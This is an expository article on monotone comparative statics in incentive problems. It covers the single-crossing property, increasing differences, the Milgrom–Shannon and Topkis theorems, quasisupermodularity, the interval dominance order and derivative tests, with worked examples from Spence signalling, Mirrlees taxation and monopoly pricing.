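# Monotone comparative statics and the single-crossing property in incentive problems

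## Why would a higher type choose a higher action?

Monotone comparative statics is the study of when a best choice moves in only one direction as circumstances change, for example when a firm with lower costs will produce more or a worker with more skill will earn more. Economists most often derive such results from a condition on preferences called the single-crossing property. It is especially important in incentive problems, where one party must deal with another whose information or actions it cannot observe.

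The party with private knowledge is called the agent, and the other party is the principal. The agent's *type*, θ, is what the agent privately knows about itself or its situation, such as a worker's skill or a driver's chance of an accident. Types run from low to high. The *action*, x, is what the agent chooses, such as how much schooling to get or how much insurance to buy. The agent ranks outcomes by a number called the *payoff* and picks the available option with the highest payoff. In many models, the payoff is v(x, θ) + m, where m is the payment the agent receives (negative if the agent pays).

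Economists classify incentive problems by what the principal cannot see. In hidden-information problems, the principal cannot see the agent's type. These are *screening* problems if the uninformed side moves first, as when an insurer who cannot tell careful drivers from careless ones offers several policies and lets customers sort themselves. They are *signalling* problems if the informed side moves first, as when a job applicant acquires a degree and employers draw conclusions from it. In hidden-effort problems, the principal cannot see the agent's action. For example, an owner who knows the season's sales but not how hard the manager worked can tie pay only to sales, which also depend on luck.

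A mechanism is a rule that assigns an action and a payment to each type. It is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by choosing the action and payment meant for another. For example, careless drivers must not prefer the policy meant for careful drivers to their own. This requirement restricts which actions the mechanism can assign to which types, whatever the payments are.

### Two types and two options

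Take a low type θ₁ and a high type θ₂, and two options: a lower action x with payment m, and a higher action x′ with payment m′. Suppose the types sort themselves the wrong way round, so that the low type picks the higher action and the high type the lower one. Each likes its own pick at least as well as the other's:

v(x′, θ₁) + m′ ≥ v(x, θ₁) + m

v(x, θ₂) + m ≥ v(x′, θ₂) + m′

Add the two inequalities. Both payments appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

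v(x′, θ₁) − v(x, θ₁) ≥ v(x′, θ₂) − v(x, θ₂).

So the low type's gain from the higher action, leaving money aside, is at least as large as the high type's. If the high type's gain is strictly larger, this is a contradiction, so the low type cannot choose the higher action while the high type chooses the lower one. The argument holds for any payment schedule and any other options on the menu.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) considers two groups of workers, with productivities of 1 and 2. Employers can see education but not productivity. Acquiring y units of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting time and unpleasantness as well as fees. To persuade the less productive group to acquire y units rather than none, an employer must raise the wage by at least y. A raise that large also attracts the more productive group, which gains at least y/2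 after the cost of education. A raise strictly between y/2 and y attracts only the more productive group. If the wage is 1 without the required education and 2 with it, the raise is 1, and any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups.

This argument depends entirely on the cost difference, which is an assumption that may be false. Spence called it critical: if education cost both groups the same, both would respond to any wage schedule in the same way, and employers could learn nothing from a degree. Spence also observed that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, since the cost of acquiring it may fall with one kind of ability and not with another.

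### Increasing differences and single crossing

The assumption in the two-type argument has a name. A payoff f(x, θ) has *increasing differences* if, for every pair of actions x′ > x and every pair of types θ′ > θ,

f(x′, θ′) − f(x, θ′) ≥ f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ).

Under increasing differences, the gain from a higher action never falls as type rises. Under strictly increasing differences, it always rises. Even under the weak version, a higher type can choose a lower action than a lower type only if both are indifferent between the two actions. Suppose the low type picks the higher action, x′, and the high type picks the lower one, x. The low type's gain from choosing x′ over x is at least zero, because it chose x′. The high type's gain is at least as large, but it is also at most zero, because the high type chose x. Both gains must therefore be zero. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture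 Notes*, uses this chain of inequalities to prove the basic monotonicity theorem, due to Donald Topkis.

For predicting choices, though, the size of a gain is more than one needs to know. An agent moves up if the gain is positive and stays put if it is negative. The *single-crossing property* keeps only this information. It holds if, whenever x′ > x and θ′ > θ,

f(x′, θ) ≥ f(x, θ) implies f(x′, θ′) ≥ f(x, θ′), and

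f(x′, θ) > f(x, θ) implies f(x′, θ′) > f(x, θ′).

Under the single-crossing property, if a lower type gains from moving from action x to a higher action x′, weakly or strictly, every higher type gains in the same sense. For a fixed pair of actions, the gain f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ) therefore crosses zero at most once as θ increases, from below, though it may equal zero over a range of types. Under the *strict single-crossing property*, if a lower type weakly gains, every higher type strictly gains, so the gain can be zero for at most one type.

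Suppose three types, in ascending order, gain −1, 3 and 1 from moving to the higher action. The lowest type refuses and the other two accept. The sign of the gain changes once, from negative to positive, so both single crossing and its strict form hold, even though the top type gains less than the middle one. Gains of −1, 0 and 0 satisfy only the weak form. The top two types are then indifferent, so the middle type might take the higher action while the top type takes the lower. According to Sarver's notes, strict single crossing ensures that a higher type never chooses a lower action than a lower type does, however agents break ties. Several types may still choose the same action.

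The gains −1, 3, 1 do not increase with type, but this doesn't matter if actions are the only thing being chosen. Multiplying every payoff of the top type by five changes the gains to −1, 3, 5, which do increase. No choice changes, because rescaling one person's payoffs leaves that person's ranking the same. This is why Wolitzky, in *Monotone Comparative Statics, with Applications to Producer Theory*, calls increasing differences a cardinal property, one that depends on the units of payoff. Single crossing is ordinal, meaning that it depends only on how each type ranks the options.

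Single crossing can fail once the principal charges money for the higher action. In the earlier example, the three types' gains were −1, 3 and 1. If these are measured in money and the principal charges 2, the net gains are −3, 1 and −1, so the middle type takes the higher action and the top type does not. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't help, because a charge of 2 costs the top type 10 in the new units. Sarver proves the general version: if the agent pays a price p per unit of action, single crossing holds at every p, positive or negative, exactly when the original payoff has increasing differences. If a higher type gains less per unit of action than a lower type, then at a price between the two gains the lower type chooses the higher action and the higher type does not. A principal designing a contract can choose such a price, so theorists who study contracts with payments of this simple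 kind usually assume increasing differences outright.

### The picture with indifference curves

The name also fits the diagram in most textbooks, which has the action on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins the combinations that one type likes equally well. If the action is costly, the curve slopes upward because the agent wants more money for doing more. The curve is flatter when the cost is lower.

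In Spence's example, the indifference curves through the point with no education and a wage of 1 are the lines 1 + y for the less productive worker and 1 + y/2 for the more productive worker, where y is education. The lines meet only at that point. An offer of 1.5 units of education and a wage of 2 lies between them. The less productive worker would need a wage of 2.5 to accept that much education and the more productive worker only 1.75, so the offer attracts only the more productive worker. Every offer that does this lies between the two lines. No offer with more education can attract only the less productive worker, because it would have to lie above the steeper line and below the flatter one, and the steeper line is higher at every positive level of education.

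The same reasoning works for curved indifference curves as long as any two curves of different types cross at most once. If they crossed again, the wedge between them would close and reopen with the types reversed. In smooth models, single crossing usually follows from the Spence–Mirrlees condition, which requires the slope of the curves (the rate at which the agent trades the action against money) to move in one direction with type.

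This diagram is easy to confuse with one that plots two types' payoffs against the action, where the curves need not cross at all. Sarver warns against drawing that one and counting where its curves meet. The single-crossing property concerns a fixed pair of actions and a varying type.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use in incentive theory. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, studied statistical decisions in which the relative likelihood of any two distributions moves in one direction as the observation increases, as it does in the normal, binomial and Poisson families. A positive function K(x, θ) has this property when K(x′, θ′)K(x, θ) ≥ K(x′, θ)K(x, θ′) for x′ > x and θ′ > θ, which is equivalent to log K having increasing differences. Samuel Karlin later built a general theory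 around such inequalities, called total positivity. According to the review *S. Karlin, Total Positivity, Vol. I*, his 1968 book has two chapters on the variation-diminishing property and its uses. Roughly, this property means that averaging a function with totally positive weights cannot increase its number of sign changes. The simplest interesting case is a function that crosses zero once.

Economists came to the condition from taxation. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) supposed that people share the same preferences over consumption and working time but differ in skill n, so that someone who works for a time h supplies nh units of labour. The government taxes earnings, since they are the natural evidence of earning power, and so determines how much a person who supplies a given amount of labour can consume. Mirrlees also assumed (B): at a given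 level of consumption, the more a person already works, the more extra consumption it takes to make up for one per cent more work. A more skilled person needs less time to supply the same labour, and so by (B) needs less extra consumption in return for supplying one per cent more. The indifference curves between labour and consumption are therefore flatter for the more skilled, as in Spence's example.

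Mirrlees used (B) to prove that, apart from limits on how long anyone can work, a pattern of labour supply across skills can arise under some tax schedule if and only if labour supplied never falls as skill rises. Mirrlees thought that few people had preferences violating (B), and showed that it holds whenever utility is the sum of one term for consumption and one for work. The "action" here is labour measured in units of output, not hours. In one class of cases, Mirrlees showed that under the optimal tax, working time tends to zero as skill grows without limit, while labour supplied never falls. The modeller chooses what counts as a higher action, and the ordering result holds only for that choice.

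### What the older method needs

Before these arguments became standard, economists mostly answered such questions with calculus. At a best choice x*(θ) inside the allowed range, a small change in the action brings no gain, so the first-order condition f_x(x*, θ) = 0 holds, where subscripts denote partial derivatives. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ and rearranging gives

dx*/dθ = −f_xθ / f_xx.

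If f_xx is negative and f_xθ is positive, the choice rises with type. The implicit function theorem justifies this step, but only under conditions that Sarver lists: a solution exists for every θ, f has continuous second derivatives, f is strictly concave in the action (which makes the solution unique), and the solution is not at the edge of the range.

Concavity is the most misleading condition. Where f_xx is positive, the formula gives the opposite sign, implying that higher types choose less, but such a point is a local minimum that nobody would choose. If the payoff has two peaks, the best choice may jump from the peak at the lower action to the one at the higher action as the type rises, which a derivative can't capture. In Sarver's monopolist example, profit is P(x)x − C(x, t), and a higher t lowers the cost of each extra unit. That is enough for output to rise with t, whatever demand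 looks like. The calculus method also requires P″(x)x + 2P′(x) − C_xx(x, t) < 0, which restricts demand in a way that is irrelevant to the conclusion. Wolitzky objects that the method wrongly makes the result look like a consequence of curvature.

More basically, the assumptions tend to fail in incentive problems because the agent's payoff includes a schedule that someone else designed. Spence's wage schedule jumps from 1 to 2 at the required level of education and is flat everywhere else. The less productive group chooses zero, which is at the edge of the range, and the more productive group chooses the point of the jump, where the wage has no derivative. The first-order condition holds for neither group. Mirrlees found the same problem with taxes. Where the schedule has a corner, people across a range of skills supply the same labour, and the first-order condition loses its meaning. Comparing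 two types' preferences still works in both cases. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, turned that comparison into a general theorem, with a condition both necessary and sufficient for the set of best choices to rise. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that considerably weaker conditions are enough for comparing only two particular sets of best choices.

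## What do the Milgrom–Shannon theorems say, and why do they hold?

A type may have more than one best choice. Suppose the available actions are 0, 1 and 2, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 1 for a low type and 2, 4 and 4 for a high type. The low type's best choices are {0, 1} and the high type's are {1, 2}. The high type's set looks higher, but both sets contain 1, and the payoffs don't determine which of its best choices either type will pick. A theorem that best choices rise with type therefore requires a rule for ranking sets.

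### Ranking sets of best choices

The usual rule is the *strong set order*. A set B is above a set A in this order if, for any a in A and any b in B, the smaller of the two lies in A and the larger lies in B. This is automatic when a ≤ b. When a > b, it requires that b also belong to A and a also belong to B. For optimal choices, this means the low type can choose 2 while the high type chooses 1 only if both options are optimal for both types.

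The sets {0, 1} and {1, 2} pass this test, since no element of {0, 1} exceeds any element of {1, 2}. So do {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, even though 2 in the lower set exceeds 1 in the higher set. The sets {0, 2} and {1, 3} fail, even though the smallest and largest elements both rise. Because 2 is in the lower set and 1 is in the higher set, the test requires 1 to be in the lower set too, and it isn't. If each set has a single element, the strong set order is the ordinary order on numbers.

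*Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* (2023) uses a looser ranking, the weak set order. It requires only that for each element of the lower set, the higher set contains one at least as high, and that for each element of the higher set, the lower set contains one at least as low. It does rank {1, 3} above {0, 2}. The paper grants that the strong set order is more demanding but finds the difference hard to interpret economically. For a single agent's choices, though, the difference has a fairly plain interpretation. If the low type's best choices among 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0 and 2, and the high type's are 1 and 3, then the low type gains from moving up from 1 to 2 while the high type loses, which single crossing rules out.

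### The theorem for one action

Let X\*(θ) be the set of actions that maximise f(x, θ) over a fixed choice set. Milgrom and Shannon proved that if f has the single-crossing property, X\*(θ′) is above X\*(θ) in the strong set order whenever θ′ > θ. The parameter θ can be a type, as here, or anything else the agent takes as given, such as a price.

The proof, which follows Sarver, uses only the definitions. Let x be a best choice for the lower type θ and y a best choice for the higher type θ′. If x ≤ y, the result is immediate, so suppose x > y.

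1. Since x is best for θ, f(x, θ) ≥ f(y, θ).
2. So the lower type weakly gains from moving up from y to x. By single crossing the higher type does too: f(x, θ′) ≥ f(y, θ′).
3. Since y is best for θ′ and x is at least as good, x is also best for θ′.
4. Now suppose that y were not best for θ. Since x is best for θ, this would mean f(x, θ) > f(y, θ).
5. By the strict half of single crossing, f(x, θ′) > f(y, θ′), which contradicts the assumption that y is best for θ′. So y is best for θ.

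Steps 3 and 5 establish the two conditions that the strong set order requires. The definition of single crossing has two parts because the weak part gives one condition and the strict part gives the other. The proof doesn't use slopes or curvature, and the choice set can be an interval, a handful of points or any other set of numbers. But both types must face the same set, because the proof compares x and y for each type.

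The theorem implies that if each type has a largest and a smallest best choice, both rise with type. In the opening example, the smallest rises from 0 to 1 and the largest from 1 to 2.

### The converse, and what it rests on

Conversely, if the set of best choices rises with type for *every* choice set, then f must have the single-crossing property.

To prove this, take any two actions x > y and any two types θ′ > θ, and let the agent choose only between x and y. Suppose the lower type weakly prefers x, so that x is one of its best choices. By the strong set order, x is then also a best choice for the higher type, because it is the larger action. So the higher type weakly prefers x. Now suppose the lower type strictly prefers x. If y were a best choice for the higher type, the strong set order would make y, the smaller action, a best choice for the lower type as well, which is a contradiction.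 So the higher type strictly prefers x. These two implications make up the single-crossing property.

The proof is short because it starts from a strong assumption, that choice is monotone from every choice set. This includes every pair of options, and monotone choice from every pair is little more than a restatement of single crossing. In a particular model, however, choices can rise with type even if single crossing fails. Amir (2005), in *Ordinal versus cardinal complementarity*, made this point about the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses its output given its rivals' output. Amir's counterexample shows that neither single crossing nor increasing differences has to hold at all output levels for a firm to produce less when its rivals produce more. Amir's necessary and sufficient conditions apply the single-crossing test only at output levels the firm would actually choose.

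Whether it is reasonable to consider every choice set depends on where the choice set comes from. A principal who writes a menu can leave gaps anywhere, as when an insurer offers two policies and nothing in between. A theorist who doesn't yet know which menu is best therefore has good reason to want a result that covers all of them. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, showed that requiring the result to hold for every choice set can also supply the ranking of the actions, if the modeller has not assumed one. But if the agent chooses from a range that technology or nature has fixed, most of the two-element sets in the proof will never arise.

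### When only intervals matter

Quah and Strulovici (2009) showed in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* that a weaker condition is enough for choice sets without gaps. One of their examples is a firm deciding how large a plant to build. For illustration, suppose the firm sells at a price of 1 and pays 0.2 for each unit of capacity. When demand is low, it can sell up to 10 units, each costing 0.1 to make. When demand is high, it can sell up to 12, but inputs are more expensive and each unit costs 0.7 to make. If the firm knows demand when it builds, its profits are as follows.

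| Capacity | Profit when demand is 10 | Profit when demand is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

If the firm can build a plant of any size, it builds 10 units of capacity when demand is low and 12 when demand is high, so its choice rises with demand even though single crossing fails. Single crossing fails because a plant of 20 units is more profitable than a plant of 6 when demand is low but less profitable when demand is high. Idle capacity costs the same per unit in both cases, but margins are thinner when demand is high, so the firm loses less by building too small. If a regulator licensed only those two sizes, the firm would build 20 units for low demand and 6 for high demand.

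The comparison between 6 and 20 doesn't matter when every capacity between them is available, because the low-demand firm would then choose neither. The *interval dominance order* leaves out such comparisons. For actions x > y and types θ′ > θ, it imposes the two implications of single crossing only if f(x, θ) ≥ f(z, θ) for every action z between y and x. In the example, 10 is more profitable than 20 when demand is low, so the pair 6 and 20 is excluded. The remaining pairs all have capacities of 10 or less, and up to 10 a larger plant is more profitable at either level of demand.

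Quah and Strulovici proved that under this condition the set of best choices from any interval rises with type. Suppose x is best for the lower type and y is best for the higher type, with x > y. Because the choice set is an interval, it contains every action between y and x, and the lower type likes x at least as well as any of them. The condition therefore applies to x and y, and the rest of the proof is the same as the earlier one. The converse also holds if the higher type has a best choice on every closed interval. Its proof uses the whole interval from y to x as the choice set, instead of only the two endpoints.

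There is a test using slopes. If the action varies continuously and the payoffs are smooth enough, it is sufficient to find a positive function α(x), never decreasing in x, such that

f_x(x, θ′) ≥ α(x) f_x(x, θ).

In the plant example, when demand is low, profit rises by 0.7 per unit of capacity up to 10 and falls by 0.2 per unit after that. When demand is high, it rises by 0.1 per unit up to 12 and then falls by 0.2. The inequality holds if α is 1/7 up to a capacity of 10 and 1 beyond it. A constant α would establish single crossing itself, but none works here, because it would have to be at most 1/7 for capacities up to 10 and at least 1 for capacities beyond 12. Quah and Strulovici used their approach to show that a lower discount rate delays the best time to stop in any optimal stopping problem, where an agent decides when to end an activity.

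### Several actions at once

When an agent chooses several things together, such as hours of work and hours of training, the choice is a vector. One vector is higher than another if it is at least as high in every component and strictly higher in some component. Many pairs, such as (2, 5) and (4, 1), therefore have no ranking.

Any two vectors have a *meet*, written x ∧ y, which takes the smaller number in each component, and a *join*, written x ∨ y, which takes the larger. The meet of (2, 5) and (4, 1) is (2, 1) and their join is (4, 5). More generally, the meet of two elements is the greatest element that is less than or equal to both, and the join is the least element that is greater than or equal to both. A *lattice* is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a meet and a join. The choice sets in this theory are usually sublattices, which contain the meet and join of any two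 of their members. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, include boxes and grids of whole numbers among their examples of sublattices. A budget is not a sublattice. If hours of work and training can total at most 5, then (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both possible but their join, (4, 4), is not.

The strong set order generalizes by replacing the smaller and larger of two elements with their meet and join. Set B is above set A if, for any a in A and b in B, a ∧ b lies in A and a ∨ b lies in B.

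Single crossing is no longer enough. Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, gives an example in which an agent can take either, both or neither of two actions. The low type's payoff is 0 from neither action, 3 from the first alone, 4 from the second alone and 0 from both. The high type's payoffs, in the same order, are 0, 6, 5 and 4. Every upward move is worth strictly more to the high type, so even strictly increasing differences hold. Yet the low type takes only the second action, (0, 1), and the high type takes only the first, (1, 0), which is neither higher nor lower than (0, 1).

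The trouble is that the two actions get in each other's way. Amir and Rietzke separate two effects of a higher parameter. The direct effect is the change in each action with the others held fixed, and single crossing makes it positive. The indirect effect comes from the way the actions respond to one another. Sarver illustrates it with two managers of one firm who share the same objective,

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y²,

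where one chooses x and the other chooses y. When t rises, both managers want to do more. But each then sees that the other has done more, which lowers the return to their own action, so they cut back, and so on. The best choices are x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6 for t between 2/5 and 4. As t goes from 1 to 2, x rises from 1/2 to 4/3 while y falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

*Quasisupermodularity* rules this out. A payoff f is quasisupermodular in the actions if, for every type θ and every pair of choices x and y,

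f(x, θ) ≥ f(x ∧ y, θ) implies f(x ∨ y, θ) ≥ f(y, θ), and

f(x, θ) > f(x ∧ y, θ) implies f(x ∨ y, θ) > f(y, θ).

Going from x ∧ y to x raises the components in which x is higher than y and leaves the others at their lower level. Going from y to x ∨ y raises the same components by the same amounts, with the others at their higher level. The condition therefore requires that if raising some actions increases the payoff when the others are low, it also does so when the others are high. In Kukushkin's example, the low type gains 3 by taking the first action alone but loses 4 by adding it to the second, so the condition fails. With only one action the condition always holds, because x ∧ y and x ∨ y are then x and y themselves.

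The full monotonicity theorem allows the choice set to change along with the type. Let f be a payoff that depends on the type and on an action chosen from a lattice. Then f is quasisupermodular in the actions and has the single-crossing property in actions and type if and only if the set of best choices rises whenever the type rises, the choice set rises in the strong set order, or both.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, let S′ be above S and let θ′ ≥ θ. Let x be a best choice for θ from S, and y a best choice for θ′ from S′.

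1. Because S′ is above S, x ∧ y is available in S and x ∨ y is available in S′.
2. Since x is best for θ in S, f(x, θ) ≥ f(x ∧ y, θ).
3. By quasisupermodularity, f(x ∨ y, θ) ≥ f(y, θ).
4. By single crossing, f(x ∨ y, θ′) ≥ f(y, θ′), because x ∨ y is at least as high as y. Since y is best for θ′ in S′, x ∨ y is also best.
5. If x ∧ y were not best for θ in S, the inequality in step 2 would be strict. The strict halves of the two conditions would then make f(x ∨ y, θ′) > f(y, θ′), so y could not be best. Hence x ∧ y is best for θ in S.

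For the converse, the two-element argument again shows that single crossing is necessary. A similar argument, with the type held fixed, gives the two implications that define quasisupermodularity. It compares choice from S = {x ∧ y, x} with choice from S′ = {y, x ∨ y}, which is above S. If the agent weakly prefers x to x ∧ y, then x ∨ y must be a best choice in S′. Otherwise y would be the only best choice in S′, but the strong set order would require x ∨ y to be a best choice too. If the agent strictly prefers x to x ∧ y, then y cannot be a best choice in S′, because the strong set order would then make x ∧ y a best choice in S.

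The part about choice sets is useful even when the action is one-dimensional, a case in which quasisupermodularity holds automatically. Raising the minimum an agent must do, or the maximum it may do, never lowers its set of optimal choices in the strong set order. But deleting the middle option from {0, 1, 2} leaves {0, 2}, which is neither above nor below the original set in that order, and an agent who used to choose 1 may move either way.

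Kukushkin reads the theorem as two separate results. Quasisupermodularity makes choices rise with the choice set, and, if the payoff is quasisupermodular, single crossing makes them rise when preferences change. On this reading, quasisupermodularity may be unnecessary when the choice set is fixed, and weaker sufficient conditions do exist, including Amir and Rietzke's for comparing just two problems. But Kukushkin also proved that quasisupermodularity is necessary in a broader sense. If preferences at one value of the parameter are not quasisupermodular, there is a problem that includes those preferences and satisfies single crossing, but in which the best choices fail to rise.

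### From sets to actual choices

A model usually needs to predict one action for each type, which requires a *selection*, a rule that picks one of each type's best choices. When a choice involves several actions, the set of best choices might have no largest member, as with {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. If the choice set is a lattice and the payoff is quasisupermodular, the join and meet of two best choices are also best choices. Sarver shows that if the lattice is also non-empty and compact, and the payoff is continuous in the actions, each type has a greatest and a least best choice. Under single crossing, both selections rise with type.

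Other selections may not be nondecreasing, because indifferent types can break ties in opposite directions. Under strict single crossing, every selection is nondecreasing. For one action, suppose that x is best for θ and y is best for θ′ > θ, with x > y. Then f(x, θ) ≥ f(y, θ), so strict single crossing gives f(x, θ′) > f(y, θ′), which contradicts y being best for θ′. With several actions, the result also needs quasisupermodularity. If y is not at least as high as x in every component, then x ∨ y is strictly higher than y. Quasisupermodularity implies that x ∨ y is at least as good as y for θ, and strict single crossing then implies that it is strictly better for θ′, again a contradiction.

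This result, like the main theorem, has a converse. Kukushkin proved that strict single crossing holds if and only if, for every totally ordered choice set, no best choice of a lower type exceeds any best choice of a higher type. Shannon (1995), in *Weak and Strong Monotone Comparative Statics*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a weaker conclusion that still guarantees at least one increasing selection.

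Different types may still choose the same action, and some must if there are more types than actions. Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, gave conditions under which the choice strictly increases. Their conditions include a stronger version of single crossing, stated in terms of derivatives, and their proof uses first-order conditions.

### Topkis's theorem, and ordinal versus cardinal conditions

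Topkis had reached the same conclusion in 1978 from stronger assumptions. Instead of single crossing, Topkis's theorem uses increasing differences, and instead of quasisupermodularity it uses *supermodularity*, which requires that

f(x ∨ y, θ) − f(y, θ) ≥ f(x, θ) − f(x ∧ y, θ).

Under supermodularity, raising some actions is worth at least as much when the others are high as when they are low. The proof fits on one line. With x best for θ and y best for θ′ > θ,

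0 ≤ f(x, θ) − f(x ∧ y, θ) ≤ f(x ∨ y, θ) − f(y, θ) ≤ f(x ∨ y, θ′) − f(y, θ′) ≤ 0.

The outer inequalities hold because x and y are best choices. The second follows from supermodularity and the third from increasing differences. Every term is therefore zero, so x ∧ y is best for θ and x ∨ y is best for θ′. Milgrom and Shannon's proof follows the same steps but uses only the sign of the gain at each one. The weaker assumptions are enough because the conclusion doesn't depend on the sizes of the gains.

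Quasisupermodularity, like single crossing, is an ordinal condition because it depends only on the signs of payoff differences. It survives any strictly increasing transformation of the payoff, even a different one for each type. Such a transformation can destroy supermodularity, as Yu (2024) points out in *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games*. Suppose that taking neither of two actions pays 0, either one alone pays 4, and both together pay 9. The second action adds 5 when the first is also taken but only 4 by itself, so the payoff is supermodular. Taking square roots gives 0, 2, 2 and 3. The second action then adds 1 when the first is also taken but 2 by itself, so the payoff is no longer supermodular, although the agent ranks the four options as before.

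Chambers and Echenique argued that supermodularity, which economists have long treated as the formal meaning of "complementary", has no empirical content in many ordinal models. In those models, assuming it does not restrict the choices that an observer could see.

The one large advantage of the cardinal conditions is that addition preserves them. If two payoffs each have increasing differences, adding the two inequalities shows that their sum does too, and the same goes for supermodularity. Single crossing restricts only the signs of payoff differences, so the sum of two payoffs that satisfy it may violate it. This is why a charge for the higher action could destroy single crossing in the earlier example with three types.

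Yu gives an example of the same failure for quasisupermodularity. It has four options: a bottom one, a top one, and two in the middle, A and B, neither ranked above the other.

| Option | One payoff | Another payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| B | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Top | 4 | −5 | −1 |

The payoff that rises from 1 to 4 is supermodular. The other payoff is quasisupermodular because moving from the bottom to A or B always lowers it, which leaves nothing further to check. In the sum, moving from the bottom to B gains 1, so quasisupermodularity requires a strict gain from A to the top, but that gain is zero. Amir and Rietzke note that quasisupermodularity can fail even after adding an increasing function of a single action, such as a subsidy for research. Theorists have found conditions under which sums keep single crossing, but these are extra assumptions.

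However, the conclusion can survive adding a cost to the payoff, even if the sum lacks the single-crossing property. Dekel and colleagues studied an agent who starts from a best choice and must pay a cost to change it after the parameter rises. With one action, the only assumption needed about the cost is that no adjustment costs less than staying put, so the cost can have jumps or fixed components. Let x be the old choice and z any lower action. The agent weakly preferred x to z before the change, so by single crossing it still does afterwards, and moving to z would cost at least as much as staying at x. So no lower action can beat x, and if a new best choice exists, at least one is no lower than x. With several actions, the result also requires quasisupermodularity, and cancelling all the upward adjustments, or all the downward ones, must never raise the cost.

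## How do you check whether a payoff has the single-crossing property?

With a handful of actions and types, a modeller can check the definition directly. Suppose the low, middle and high types rank actions 1, 2 and 3, best first, as 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 3-2-1. As the type rises, the preference between 2 and 3 switches to the higher action at the middle type, and the preferences between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3 switch at the high type. No preference switches back, so single crossing holds.

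Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, derives a quick test for single crossing. If no type is indifferent between any two actions, the ranking of each pair of actions can switch at most once as type rises. Since n actions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the types can have at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. With three actions, that is four of the six possible rankings, so a population with five violates single crossing no matter how one orders the people and the actions.

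When actions or types vary continuously, there are too many pairs to list, and calculus is easier.

### The cross-partial derivative

If the action and the type both range over intervals and f is smooth, increasing differences hold exactly when the cross-partial derivative f_xθ is never negative. To see why, take actions x′ > x and types θ′ > θ. The amount by which the higher type's gain exceeds the lower type's,

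[f(x′, θ′) − f(x, θ′)] − [f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ)],

is the integral of f_xθ over the rectangle of actions from x to x′ and types from θ to θ′. If f_xθ is never negative, neither is the integral. If f_xθ is negative at some point, it is negative on a small rectangle around that point, and increasing differences fail there.

One derivative is enough if only one of the two variables is continuous. If types are discrete, the test is whether f_x never falls as the type rises. If actions are discrete, the test is whether f_θ never falls as the action rises.

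If the cross-partial derivative is negative, choices fall as the parameter rises. In an exercise from Sarver, a person with wealth w chooses how much income i to earn. The payoff is u(w + i) − e(i), where u is the value of money and e is the disutility of effort. The cross-partial derivative in income and wealth is u″(w + i), which is zero or negative if extra money matters less to richer people. Richer people then earn no more than poorer people, whatever the shape of e.

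A payoff that jumps needs a separate check. Suppose a firm pays nothing if it produces nothing, and pays a fixed cost F(t) plus a variable cost V(x, t) if it produces x > 0, with V(0, t) = 0. If a higher t lowers the marginal cost, the cross-partial test works among positive outputs, but it doesn't cover the decision to open, which also depends on the fixed cost. Sarver's condition for the whole range is that F must not rise with t and V_xt must not be positive. If F rose with t, a firm could shut down at a higher t even though each extra unit had become cheaper to make.

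With several actions, the cross-partial derivative of the payoff with respect to each action and the type must be zero or positive. Supermodularity also requires the cross-partial derivative for every pair of actions to be zero or positive. In the earlier example of the two managers, the cross-partial derivatives with t are 3 and 1, but the cross-partial derivative for the two actions is −2, so the payoff fails the second test.

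All these tests apply to every value of the parameter at once. Amir and Rietzke give weaker conditions for comparing just two problems, which can also be checked with simple comparisons of derivatives. In their proof, they insert a third problem between the two and compare each with it.

### Transforming the payoff

A payoff that fails the cross-partial test may still satisfy single crossing. You can show that it does by finding a strictly increasing transformation that gives the payoff increasing differences, because such a transformation leaves every choice unchanged.

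Take a monopolist with unit cost c who sets a price p and sells D(p) units. Profit is (p − c)D(p), and its cross-partial derivative in price and cost is −D′(p). If demand falls as the price rises, this is positive and the work is done. But suppose some buyers take a high price as a sign of quality, so that the firm sells 10 units at a price of 4 and 12 units at a price of 6. Raising the price from 4 to 6 then increases profit by

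12(6 − c) − 10(4 − c) = 32 − 2c,

which falls as cost rises. Increasing differences fail, although the higher price is better at every cost below 4.

The logarithm of profit is log(p − c) + log D(p). Its cross-partial derivative in p and c is 1/(p − c)², because the demand term does not depend on c. This is positive, so the best price never falls when cost rises, whatever the shape of demand.

The same result follows without calculus. For p′ > p > c, the higher price is at least as profitable as the lower one exactly when

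(p′ − c)/(p − c) ≥ D(p)/D(p′).

The left side equals 1 + (p′ − p)/(p − c), which rises with c, and the right side doesn't depend on c. So if the higher price is worth charging at one cost, it is also worth charging at any higher cost below the lower price.

The logarithm of profit is defined only when profit is positive, so the argument covers only prices above c at which the firm sells something. If the firm can make a profit, this restriction excludes no optimal price. The remaining set of prices depends on c, but it rises with c in the strong set order, so the monotonicity theorem still applies.

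Sarver uses the same transformation to study how price depends on the elasticity of demand. Demand is D(p) = p^(−α), so buyers respond more strongly to price when α is higher. Profit has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α, but its logarithm, −α log p + log(p − c), has a cross-partial derivative of −1/p, so the best price falls as α rises. For α above 1, the best price is αc/(α − 1), which is 2c when α is 2 and 1.5c when α is 3.

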